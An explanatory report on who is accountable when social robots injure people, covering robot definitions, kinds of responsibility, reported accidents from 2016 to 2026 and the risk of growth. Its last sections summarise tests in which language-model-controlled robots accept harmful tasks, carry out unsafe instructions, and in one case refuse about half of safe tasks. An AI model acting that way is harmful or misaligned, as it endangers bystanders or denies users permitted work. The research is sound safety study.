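# Accountability for Injuries Caused by Social Robots

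## What are social robots, and what does accountability for an accident mean?

A social robot is a robot designed to work among people and interact with them. Examples include robots that carry plates in restaurants, remind care-home residents to take their medicine, play with children, deliver parcels along pavements and perform in theme parks. Some have hurt people around them. The injured person may then want an explanation, an apology and money, and different people may owe each of these. English speakers call all of these people "responsible", which is one reason people arguing about robot accidents so easily misunderstand each other.

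Older robots mostly worked away from people. Factories have used assembly-line robots since the 1960s, keeping them inside safety cages and under the care of trained staff. Other early robots worked on undersea wrecks, unexploded bombs and the surface of Mars. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) calls these the first wave. Second-wave robots work uncaged in homes, hospitals, shopping malls and streets, where many of the people nearby are children, old or ill, and have had little preparation. Winfield and colleagues count every second-wave robot as a social robot, including self-driving cars, though a footnote acknowledges that this is broader than the usual sense. Under their definition, even a delivery robot that doesn't speak is a social robot, because it works among the public.

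The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" and a service robot as one that does useful tasks for humans or equipment, in personal or professional use. Its general terms do not include "social robot", and neither does the draft revision dated December 2025 (ISO, 2025). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, gives a narrower definition: "an intelligent service robot designed to interact with humans". It refers the reader to ISO for the meaning of "intelligent service robot", but the nearest ISO definition is in an edition since withdrawn. That edition describes an intelligent robot as one that senses its environment or interacts with outside sources, and adapts its behaviour (ISO, 2012). The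 definition is broad enough that ISO's own examples include any mobile robot that avoids collisions.

Most machines fall into the same class under the broad and narrow senses. The two senses differ in health care, because ISO does not regard a medical robot as a service robot, however closely it works with patients. ISO classifies these robots by use rather than construction. It noted in 2012 that an articulated arm on a production line is an industrial robot, while a similar arm that serves food is a service robot.

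### From sensors to motors

Every robot of this kind runs a loop. Sensors take readings of the robot itself (the angle of a joint, the tilt of the body) and its surroundings (camera images, distances, touch). The embedded AI is the software that turns these readings into a decision about what to do next. It then sends commands to the actuators, the motors and other mechanisms that produce motion, and the motion changes what the sensors read. A smeared lens, a wrong classification and a worn brake can all lead to the same collision, and a bystander could not tell which fault caused it.

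The decision part of the loop can work in different ways. In scripted movement, the robot plays back a sequence that a programmer or animator fixed beforehand. Under remote control, a human steers in real time. (ISO calls a purely remote-controlled arm a "robotic device" rather than a "robot" because it has no autonomy.) With learned behaviour, engineers specify a goal and a training procedure that produces the movements.

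One machine may use all of these at once. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-legged robot that Disney built for live shows, 66 centimetres tall and weighing 15.4 kilograms. Artists first draw the motions they want. A learning program then practises them in simulation and receives a numerical reward for imitating them closely and keeping the robot balanced. Engineers disturb the simulated robot at random so that what the program learns will also work on a real floor. The result is a "policy", a function that takes the robot's measured state and the current command and returns the next action for the joints. Disney trained one policy for standing, one for walking and several for short set pieces. During the show, a person with a two-joystick controller sets the direction, speed and gaze and triggers animations, while the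 policies compute the leg movements. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes Disney's later robot of the film character, which was trained and is controlled in the same way, with extra penalties in training for overheated neck motors and noisy footsteps.

Suppose a robot like this steps on a child's foot. The person with the joysticks chose the direction, an artist chose the style of walking, and the exact placement of the foot came out of training. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) call such systems under-specified, meaning that they reach goals without an explicit set of instructions, which leaves more uncertainty about what they will do. Mixed control also makes it harder to establish who or what moved the robot. In what ISO calls semi-autonomous mode, the person's input can override the program, or the program can override the person,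 for instance to avoid a collision, so one has to know which had priority at that moment.

### The parties around one robot

A restaurant might use a wheeled robot to carry dishes from the kitchen to the tables. ISO's *Robotics* (2023), a safety-management standard for businesses that provide services with robots, includes food delivery in restaurants among its examples. It distinguishes the provider of the robot, the provider of the service, the users and third parties. These categories are a little coarse for analysing an accident, because the provider of the robot may be several firms that know different things.

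| Party | In the restaurant | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and model suppliers | Maker of the camera; developer of the software that detects people | Its own tests, seldom the dining room | The part or model, before sale or by an update |
| Manufacturer | Firm that designs and sells the robot | The whole design and its test records; data from robots in use, if customers share them | Hardware, core software, the permitted range of settings, the manual |
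| Integrator | Firm that adapts the robot to this dining room | The floor plan and the settings, rarely the inside of a learned model | Map, routes, speed and clearance, within the permitted range |
| Operator | The restaurant | Daily use, complaints, narrow escapes | Where and when the robot runs, staff training, whether to use it at all |
| Controller | Waiter with the tablet | The robot and the room, while looking | Start, stop and steer |
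| User | Diner taking a dish from the tray | The robot's outward behaviour | Their own conduct |
| Bystander | Diner at the next table | Perhaps nothing until contact | Very little |

The people who can change the most about the robot are usually the furthest from the dining room. To address this, the standard calls for the robot's provider to supply information for safe use and for the business running the robot to report back what it learns in operation. How well this works depends on both sides doing it.

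The boundary between manufacturer and integrator follows ISO's distinction between a robot's control program and its task program. The control program defines what the robot can do. It usually exists before installation, and only the manufacturer can modify it afterwards. The task program tells the robot what to do in a particular job, and others can modify it too. Suppliers provide parts to the manufacturer. Disney's Olaf, for example, uses actuators from other companies, including Unitree, a Chinese firm that also sells complete robots. One company can fill several rows of the table, as when a manufacturer sets up and runs its own machines.

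In the table, "operator" means the institution that puts the robot to use. Winfield and colleagues use the word the same way in their sample record, which lists a NAO humanoid robot with Aldebaran as its manufacturer and the Bristol Robotics Lab as its operator. ISO uses "operator" differently, for a person who starts, monitors and stops the robot. Here, whoever holds the controls is called the controller. Confusing the operator with the controller can make a waiter seem answerable for a decision that the restaurant's owner made.

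### Accidents, near misses and harm

An accident is an unintended event that harms someone, and a robot can be involved in one without touching the person. Winfield and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who lives with an assistance robot whose functions include calling for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, and the paramedics find the robot wandering aimlessly. The robot seems not to have called for help. Even if it never touched her, its failure to call is part of the accident because it may have made her injuries worse.

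A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The aviation industry takes near misses seriously. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a badly specified maintenance procedure that leads to a technical failure and an abandoned take-off. In the restaurant, a near miss might be a robot that clips a chair seconds after a child has left it. Someone has to recognize it as a near miss, though, and a waiter may see only a robot bumping a chair.

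Physical harm covers bruises, burns, fractures and death. Psychological harm is harder to define. Winfield and colleagues include deception (as when a user comes to believe that a robot cares for them), too much trust in the robot or reliance on it, and violations of privacy or dignity. These violations fit a little awkwardly, because a robot's camera can violate the privacy of someone who never finds out and feels no distress. The draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* that went to a vote in August 2024 has a clause on mental stress as well as clauses on collisions. But it is much less clear what an investigator would look for than after a collision, because a lonely person's growing attachment to a machine does not happen at a particular time and place.

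### One accident, several kinds of responsibility

In the restaurant example, the manual recommends that the robot keep half a metre from people but permits less. The aisles are narrow and the owner wants faster service, so the integrator has set the distance to twenty centimetres. On a busy evening, a waiter sends the robot out with soup. A diner pushes back her chair and steps into the aisle, half bent. The developer of the detection software trained it mostly on images of people standing upright, and it detects her too late for the robot to stop. The robot knocks her over, and she breaks a wrist.

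Causal responsibility concerns what made the accident happen. Porter and colleagues suggest that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. Here the set includes the robot's speed, the short distance, the late detection and the diner's step. Without the short distance, the remaining conditions would not have produced a fall, so the setting was a cause. The same is true of the diner's step, though nobody would say that she was at fault for standing up. Porter and colleagues mention that NHS England, in its guidance, tells people who investigate patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because it is associated with blame. They think this worry can be overdone, since being a cause is only one of the conditions for being to blame.

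The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The robot does not meet the third. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act differently. The waiter acted freely but did not know that anyone had shortened the distance. The integrator had read the manual, had seen the aisles and could have refused. The software developer is a harder case, which depends largely on whether it knew that its model would be used around people getting out of chairs. Some philosophers suspect that there may be accidents involving learning machines for which no human meets the conditions, a supposed "responsibility gap".

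Blame is a reaction that can include resentment, reproach, a demand for an apology, and sometimes punishment. Porter and colleagues argue that a person deserves it only if they were morally responsible and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. If the integrator had tested the shorter distance with people rising from chairs, and the robot had stopped every time, the integrator would still have to explain the choice, but blame would be much harder to justify. People don't always follow this standard when they blame someone, and the owner may well shout at the waiter.

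Liability is the legal duty to compensate, although Porter and colleagues also use the word for criminal punishment. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the usual route is negligence. The diner would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care, that they breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty covers. Under strict liability for defective products, she would not need to prove carelessness. An employer can also be vicariously liable, which means that it pays for a wrong its employee committed. If the waiter had seen her stand up and ignored the stop button, the restaurant could owe her money even if its owner was absent. *What's my role? (2024)* states that one can be held vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. This can be consistent with Porter and colleagues' view that causation is a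 condition of liability, because someone's conduct must still have caused the harm, even if someone else has to pay for it.

Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and to answer for it. The definition that Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed in 2007 was meant for public bodies in the European Union, but it carries over well. He treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone falls short of this. If the manufacturer posted the robot's data on its website, anyone could read them, but no one in particular would be in a position to ask why the manual permitted twenty centimetres. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for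 something else, namely deserving blame.)

Accountability and liability can therefore each exist without the other. The restaurant's insurer could pay the diner in return for her silence, without anyone explaining what happened. Or the manufacturer could answer all of a regulator's questions, persuade the regulator that the design was sound, and owe nothing.

It is unclear whether a manufacturer that talks to a safety investigator has been held to account. In aviation, as Winfield and colleagues describe it, the information investigators collect after a major accident may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, so that people will talk openly. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, but he accepts informal ones, such as bad publicity. He also counts ombudsmen as holding others to account, though they can often only expose a failure and leave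 it to others to act. On the same grounds, an investigator who publishes findings and recommendations seems to hold the manufacturer to account. But if everyone is free to ignore the recommendations, the manufacturer has explained itself without really having to answer for anything.

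## What injuries have robots caused so far?

Robots have killed dozens of factory workers since the late 1970s. The injuries reported among the public are fewer and mostly milder: bruises, cuts, a broken finger and some lost teeth. These records can't be used to compare danger, because government agencies and researchers have counted factory deaths, however imperfectly, while nearly everything known about accidents with social robots comes from news stories and phone videos.

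### Factories and operating theatres

Robert Williams was probably the first person to die in an industrial robot accident, at a Ford casting plant in January 1979. Four decades later, when factories were using more than 2.4 million robots, Winfield and colleagues found surprisingly few accident statistics. They searched for the word "robot" in the accident list of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. The list goes back to 1984, and they found 43 accidents, all involving injuries and 29 of them fatal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research body, had counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. In 2023, NIOSH researcher Larry Layne published a new count of only 41, although it covered a period two years longer.

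Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the records are worded and which cases each search included. A keyword search for "robot" misses a death if the inspector called the machine a "manipulator" or an "automated arm". Researchers also have to decide whether to count a death involving a driverless warehouse truck, or one in which a worker fell while repairing an arm that was switched off.

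Two thirds of the accidents on the OSHA list were fatal. A Finnish study that Winfield and colleagues summarise looked at 25 severe accidents with robots or manipulators between 1989 and 2006, and only three were fatal. It is much more likely that the American list misses most of the accidents that people survived than that American robots are far deadlier than Finnish ones.

The Finnish study is also the more useful for thinking about social robots. Most of Finland's 6,000 or so robots stood in small work cells, where people routinely stepped inside the machine's reach to do simple jobs. In most of the accidents, the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect while the worker was within its working area. Sometimes the movement was normal, and the worker had forgotten about it or was thinking of something else. Poor safeguarding was a significant cause. Only about a fifth of the accidents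 happened while the robot was running automatically without a disturbance, and many happened while someone was trying to clear a fault. Very roughly, the figures amount to one severe accident a year for every 4,000 robots, or a higher rate if Finland had fewer robots in the earlier years.

Surgical robots are the only group for which someone has counted uses as well as accidents. Another study that Winfield and colleagues cite examined 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collected between 2000 and 2013. It found 144 deaths, 1,391 patient injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Surgeons carried out more than 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, so there was about one reported death per 12,000 procedures and one reported injury per 1,260. Patients die during surgery for many reasons, so the robot did not necessarily cause every reported death, and hospitals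 may have left other events unreported. Malfunctions outnumbered deaths and injuries together by more than five to one, so a record of injuries alone would have left out most of what went wrong.

Neither group is much help in estimating how often a robot in a shopping mall will hurt someone. A trained surgeon controls the surgical robot while the patient lies still, and factory workers at least know that the robot is there.

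### Accidents among the public, 2016 to 2022

Winfield and colleagues knew of one injury caused by a social robot, not counting cars, and only because the national press had covered it. In July 2016, a security robot patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in California collided with a 16-month-old boy. The robot, a Knightscope K5, was about 1.5 metres tall and weighed about 136 kilograms. It steered itself and, because its job was to move among shoppers, no barrier separated it from them. According to his mother's account in Fortune (2016), the robot knocked the boy down and ran over his foot. Knightscope said that the robot had veered away to avoid the boy, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had then stopped. The boy's leg was bruised. The robot's data might have settled whether it stopped, but the public had only the company's description of them.

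In Shenzhen, by contrast, the organisers and the manufacturer agreed on what the operator had done. At a technology fair there in November 2016, a robot drove into the glass of an exhibition stand. The glass fell and shattered, and a fragment cut a visitor's ankle. According to the Chinese newspaper People's Daily (人民日报), in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026), the organisers announced at the time that an employee of the exhibitor had pressed the forward key instead of the reverse key. The manufacturer said that the robot's quality had nothing to do with the accident and that it had compensated the visitor. It added that the robot's face cover had been open, which switched off the obstacle sensing, and that the employee had then failed to press stop in time.

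The manufacturer's two statements are hard to reconcile. If opening a cover disables the obstacle sensing while the robot can still drive, the robot was designed that way, and that design removed the protection that might have made pressing the wrong key harmless.

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm gripped and broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at a tournament event in Moscow. The arm was moving automatically, and only a chessboard separated it from the boy. Sergey Lazarev, the president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the Russian news agency TASS that the federation had hired the robot, that it had appeared at many earlier events without trouble, and that the boy had moved before giving it time to respond. Another chess official said that the boy had broken the safety rules. He may well have, but a rule that relies on a seven-year-old's patience is weak protection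 against a machine that can break his finger.

### Humanoid shows and a robot dog, 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent cases come from China, where malls, parks and museums put on shows with dancing or fighting humanoid robots. In November 2025, one of these robots knocked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth at a science museum in Xiangyang. Several more accidents followed within months.

In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall was performing in a mall in Chengdu when it left its preset path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator in the front row who could not get out of the way in time. The magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), reported soft-tissue bruising and noted that the performance area had no physical barrier. Its account includes no statement from the mall or the robot's owner and does not identify a controller.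 An entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), attributes the collision to a malfunction. That may be right, but the entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", and a wrong command from a controller could also have sent the robot off its path.

The same monitor attributes a March accident in Shaanxi province to an "AI malfunction". According to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a humanoid dancing in a mall struck a child in the face with its arm, did not detect the child, and continued its routine. But a robot that plays back a fixed dance and has no software for detecting people would do the same when working as designed.

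Another accident that month, in the city of Linyi, makes this reading more plausible. Hu (胡, 2026) describes it in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Four humanoids were performing martial arts on a stage in a mall. Staff had put up a warning line and repeatedly told people to keep back, but some children climbed over the line to touch the robots, and a robot's leg hit one of the boys. Someone at the firm that had rented out the robots said that a robot cannot stop performing in time once it has received a command. If so, a controller who saw the boy coming could have done little to prevent the accident.

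The best-known case happened in Urumqi, Xinjiang, on 1 June 2026. A humanoid robot in a clown wig was giving a martial-arts show at an amusement park in the city's botanical garden when it swung round and kicked a boy in the stomach. He crouched down in pain. China Newsweek reported that many children were watching from close by, with no solid barrier. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, identifies the robot as probably a G1 made by the Chinese firm Unitree and treats the cause of the kick as unknown.

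The boy was not seriously hurt, but his parents were angry with the park. His mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. TVB News's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that the parents went to the police and that the park was criticised for not apologising.

Who was controlling the robot is less clear. NDTV presents the accident as raising questions about "autonomous robots". But in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT en Español, the parents insist that the robot was not autonomous and that staff were operating it. Both descriptions could be partly true. An employee may have chosen when the robot kicked by pressing a button, while software controlled the path of its leg.

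Also in June 2026, a robot dog injured a two-year-old girl outside a robot shop in Wuhan. Her family told People's Daily that another child was controlling the dog. The girl squatted down to play with it, and it suddenly ran into her and hurt her forehead. The family said there were no safety notices and staff gave no warning. A shop assistant said staff normally tell children to keep their distance, rarely let very young children take part, and stand beside any child who is operating a robot, but the assistant did not know exactly what had happened this time. The shop said it would put up a fence and mark out a separate play area.

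Reports since August 2026 have described damage and narrow escapes. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), whose summary is again AI-generated, describes several humanoids that crashed into barriers, thrashed about or broke at the waist during preparations for a robot sports competition and a trade conference. It mentions property damage but no injuries. *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026), in The Beijing News (新京报), describes a video that emerged on 1 September from a shop in Saratov, Russia. A customer offered a robot his hand, got no response and shoved it. The robot hopped and swung a leg at him, and he dodged. Some viewers suspected the video was staged, and the shop had not commented. The video shows a near miss if it is genuine, but it could also be an advertisement.

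### Harm without contact

A robot can put someone in hospital without touching them. TVB News reported in June 2026 that an elderly woman in Macao had gone to hospital after a robot startled her, and a Hong Kong lawmaker spoke of other people who had called the police after a similar fright. Harm from conversation is harder to document. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested Kumma, a talking teddy bear sold by the company FoloToy and running on a language model from OpenAI. In longer conversations, the bear told them where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sex in detail. FoloToy suspended sales, then resumed them later that month after what it called a safety review. The people talking to the bear were adult testers, so this is good evidence of a hazard and no evidence that a child came to harm. (A toy that talks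 but does not move is hardly a robot by ISO's definition, though a manufacturer could put the same software into one that walks.)

### Why there is no injury rate

Measuring how dangerous social robots are requires dividing the number of injuries by exposure, such as the hours that robots spend working near people. Nobody has counted those hours. Suppose that humanoid shows injured twenty people in a year. If the shows totaled 20,000 hours, there was one injury per thousand hours, and a mall with a one-hour show every day could expect an injury about every three years. If they totaled 20 million hours, the same mall could expect one about every 2,700 years. The published cases are compatible with either rate.

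The cluster of accidents in 2026 does not show that robots are becoming more dangerous. Hu cites a forecast that the Chinese robot-rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew as fast, ten times as many accidents would mean the same risk per show. People also film robots more readily after a video of a kick has spread widely, so more accidents may be recorded.

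The number of injuries is unknown. A former employee of a robot-rental company told Hu that colleagues' robots had bumped into children during shows, and collisions like these rarely make the news. A lawyer whom Hu interviewed said that there is almost no history of claims from which to set insurance prices, so insurers' records are unlikely to show how many injuries occur. Even a serious injury can take a long time to become widely known. The Xiangyang accident drew wide attention only nine months later. A 2024 collision between a delivery robot and a small child in a Chaozhou restaurant reached a court because the two sides could not agree on compensation.

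The amount of press coverage is a poor guide to how severe an injury was. The AI Incident Database has 27 press reports on the toddler with the bruised leg in California and two on the visitor cut by broken glass in Shenzhen. The databases also offer little independent confirmation of press accounts. The Urumqi entry, for example, is itself based on five press reports.

Robots injured ten people in the cases above, at least eight of them children. Children may be at greater risk because they come close, move suddenly and have their faces at the height of a robot's arm or foot. But the former rental worker also said that adults have grown used to the shows and that most of the people who gather round are children. Injuries to children may also get more attention, because a video of a robot kicking a child spreads faster than one of a robot bumping into an adult. These cases are not enough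 to tell which explanations are correct.

The known accidents are even less informative about private places. Almost all happened in front of an audience, and none happened in a private home or a care home. That could mean that care robots are safe, that few are in use, or that nobody is there to film when someone falls beside one in a bedroom.

The causes of these injuries are also hard to determine. People's Daily points out that footage alone cannot show whether the robot failed to detect a person, received a wrong command, or was working in an unsuitable place. Adding up the cases therefore would not reliably show what share of accidents are the controller's fault. But even without knowing who or what started the Urumqi kick, we can say that a solid fence beyond the reach of the robot's leg would have kept it from landing.

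## Why are accidents with social robots expected to become more common?

Injuries from social robots could become more common even if every robot became safer, because there will be more robots. Winfield and colleagues made a stronger forecast in 2020, that accidents would be more likely per robot than in factories. They gave five reasons but no numbers. The accidents since then fit a rise in the total fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence about the accident rate, because nobody knows how many hours the robots worked.

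### More robots, more hours near people

Suppose 10,000 robots each spend 500 hours a year near people and cause one injury per million hours. Together they work 5 million hours and injure 5 people a year. Now suppose manufacturers cut the injury rate to a tenth while the number of robots grows to a million. These robots work 500 million hours and injure 50 people a year. Injuries rise tenfold, even though a family that buys a robot faces a tenth of the earlier risk (one injury per 20,000 years of service instead of one per 2,000). To hold the total at 5, manufacturers would have to make the robots a hundred times safer.

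The figures are invented, but growth on this scale is plausible. The research firm iiMedia expects China's robot-rental market to grow tenfold in 2026, China Newsweek reported in August, and the brokerage East Money Securities expects the market for performing robots to pass 10 billion yuan that year. One leading manufacturer cut the price of a humanoid to 99,000 yuan in 2025, and some newer models cost less than 10,000 yuan. If rental prices fell too, a tenfold rise in spending would pay for more than ten times as many shows. However, both market figures are forecasts, and spending is only a rough measure of the hours robots spend near people.

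Worldwide forecasts for humanoids are even less certain. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, counted over 160 models from more than 120 companies. They found no market estimate believable, and those they list for 2032 range from $2 billion to $77 billion. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described humanoids as still far from ready for private homes. If that is right, people may have little exposure to them at home for now.

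### Five reasons to expect more accidents per robot

Winfield and colleagues consider closeness to people the greatest risk, and the evidence supports this reason best. At the shows in Xiangyang, Chengdu and Urumqi, no solid barrier stood between the humanoids and the spectators they hurt. Closeness also explains much of the difference from factories. A caged robot arm spends nearly all its working hours with nobody in reach, so it has few chances to hurt anyone, however powerful it is. A social robot could be far safer per hour spent near people and still injure more of them in a year, because it spends many more hours near them.

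Their second reason is that the users are untrained. People who run industrial robots have to take courses, whereas a social robot's users get about as much preparation as the buyer of a vacuum cleaner. At some recent shows the controllers lacked training as well. A manager at the Xiangyang museum said that the controller, a full-time employee of a technology company, was still in training. An amusement-park manager told China Newsweek that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business. His park trains all its staff, uses four regular controllers, adds a safety attendant to every show and clears the area before large movements. Operators can therefore correct a lack of training fairly cheaply, but the park manager admitted that such precautions depend entirely on each business's self-discipline.

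The third reason is that social robots work in unpredictable surroundings. Engineers arrange a factory around its robots, but a restaurant has chairs, spilled drinks and running children. The known accidents support this reason only weakly, because a humanoid playing back a fixed dance would ignore its surroundings even in a tidy room. Laboratory tests of robots that respond to their surroundings are better evidence.

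The last two reasons are a wider range of harms and the roles that robots play. Counting deception, over-trust and lost privacy as harm means that more events count as accidents, but it doesn't make physical injury more likely. Roles can change the physical risk as well. A robot that reminds someone to take medicine can hurt them by failing to give the reminder, and one that lifts a person out of bed can drop them. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to do this kind of lifting, and they rank support for elderly and disabled people among the uses with the highest stakes. Both reasons are plausible but still mostly untested. The evidence since 2020 consists of a few incidents in which robots frightened people and a talking bear that gave adult testers dangerous advice, with no well-documented accident in a care home.

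### Why switching a robot off can be dangerous

A two-legged robot may fall over when someone switches it off, because it stands only while its motors keep correcting its balance, many times a second. A restaurant robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright without power. A factory arm is bolted to the floor, and its emergency stop cuts the power and applies the brakes, so the arm stays where it is.

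The points where a robot touches the floor mark out an area called the support polygon, and a motionless robot stays upright only while its centre of mass is above that area. A walking robot repeatedly leaves this position and catches itself with the next step. If the power fails mid-step, it cannot catch itself and falls. Locking the joints does not solve the problem, because a rigid body also falls if it leans too far. Prather and Keller therefore warn that a humanoid with its brakes on and its power off is not necessarily safe. The humanoids in their survey have an average weight of 66 kilograms and an average height of 163 centimetres, and almost all have hard shells. One that collapsed could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

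One report ranks the ways a robot could respond to a fault or a stop command. The most basic response is to lose power. It is better for the robot to brake its joints, or to curl up so that it takes less space and covers its dangerous edges. A more capable robot looks around and moves into a safe position, keeping some power in its joints to do so even if the main supply fails. The best response requires the robot to always move so that it would fall away from people if it suddenly collapsed. However, the more advanced responses need working sensors and software, and a fault in either may be why someone pressed the stop button.

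The controller at a show may face a bad choice, because cutting the power could stop a kick but also drop the robot onto a child. Spectators are safer from both dangers if they stand farther away than both the robot's full height and the reach of its kick.

### Situations missing from the training

Learned controllers add another cause of accidents. A learned controller still sends commands to the motors in situations quite unlike its training, and nothing guarantees that those commands are sensible. For example, a robot trained on dry, level floors will still try to walk down a wet ramp.

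Engineers can train a robot for a wider range of conditions, as Disney's did, but not for every condition it could meet. Twenty floor surfaces, twenty loads, twenty kinds of push and twenty postures already make 160,000 combinations. Prather and Keller judge that testing a humanoid in all the conditions that matter would be at the limits of what is practical.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes generalization, meaning good performance in new situations, as a major remaining challenge for models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. This is one reason engineers have begun to use large general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude for planning. These models can handle a much wider range of situations, but they make other errors, such as planning a path that avoids every obstacle but ends with a phone in a bowl of water.

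Zhu and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that some models that worked smoothly near people in simulation became overly cautious near real people. Too much caution is safer than too little, but the result shows that simulations do not reliably predict how a model will behave in a real room.

### Tests of robots run by language models

In these systems, a language model, or a vision-language model that also processes images, chooses the robot's actions, and other software moves its joints. Most robots in the known accidents probably did not work this way, so the tests are mainly relevant to future accidents.

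In an early test that is still widely cited, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) told four chatbots of December 2023 that they controlled a robot and asked them to rate tasks as acceptable or not. The chatbots accepted 10, 8, 3 and 1 of the harmful tasks. All four accepted taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. Wording mattered a great deal. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. No robot moved, and the researchers ran each prompt once, which was enough for their purpose because they count a system as unsafe after a single dangerous answer. The chatbots were almost two years old when the study came out in a journal and King's College London announced, in *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*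 (2025), that such robots were "currently unsafe".

Newer models can identify danger well from written descriptions, but less well from video. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark partly from reports by American emergency departments. From written scenarios, the three best models picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. With videos, GPT-5's accuracy was 40% lower and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. The researchers also gave models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point out objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

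Spotting a collision in time is harder still. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested three models as safety monitors that had to classify the current danger or warn of imminent contact. The models' best score was 56%, on a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight. A human expert scored only 74% on the same clips, so some of them must have been hard to judge from video alone.

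Better planning may prevent fewer accidents than one would hope. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on tasks such as putting down a knife when a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task, but putting it in a drawer is safer. The best planner failed to find a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, yet more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. Across the models, the share of tasks completed safely was roughly the share for which the model found a workable plan multiplied by the share in which it avoided the danger.

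The share of plans that work and are dangerous is therefore about F × (1 − A). If A stays at 50% while F rises from 50% to 100%, safe and dangerous completions both double from 25% to 50%. A clumsy robot does less harm because some of its dangerous plans fail. Among the 18 open-source models, F rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, while A rose by only 4.5. Three commercial models that reason at length before answering did much better, with A between 71% and 81%, so slow improvement in A is not inevitable.

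*Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) connected six AI models to a real two-armed robot and tested each model 20 times on each of four unsafe instructions. The instructions were to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver in a toaster, and put a lithium battery in a pot of water. Four of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, usually refused to stab the doll, but no model refused any of the other tasks more than once in 20 trials. The models seem to detect violence much more readily than fire hazards.

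Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of dangers in 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot. In some, the danger appeared halfway through, as when a cat jumped into a laundry basket just as the robot was about to put a dumbbell in it. The six models caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs, counting close calls such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. They then added a separate model that checks each task, each action and each irreversible step against the camera images. Harm fell for all six models, and four caused none on the physical robot. Thirteen tasks are too few to show that this eliminates the danger, but the result suggests that much of the harm can be prevented without retraining the models.

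Too much caution can also lower a model's score. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right kind of response, identified the risk and proposed a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. On the single images, it went ahead in only 4.6% of the cases that called for a refusal, a question or a precaution, but it restricted or refused 49.2% of the safe tasks.

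The same model almost never refused the burner or the toaster. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the tasks differ. But Cui and colleagues also had the models choose from a list that included refusal, which may itself have prompted them to take safety into account. Similarly, Azeem and colleagues noticed that chatbots stopped more of the harmful tasks when the prompt included a question about whether each task was acceptable. A person giving orders to a robot at home is unlikely to add that question.

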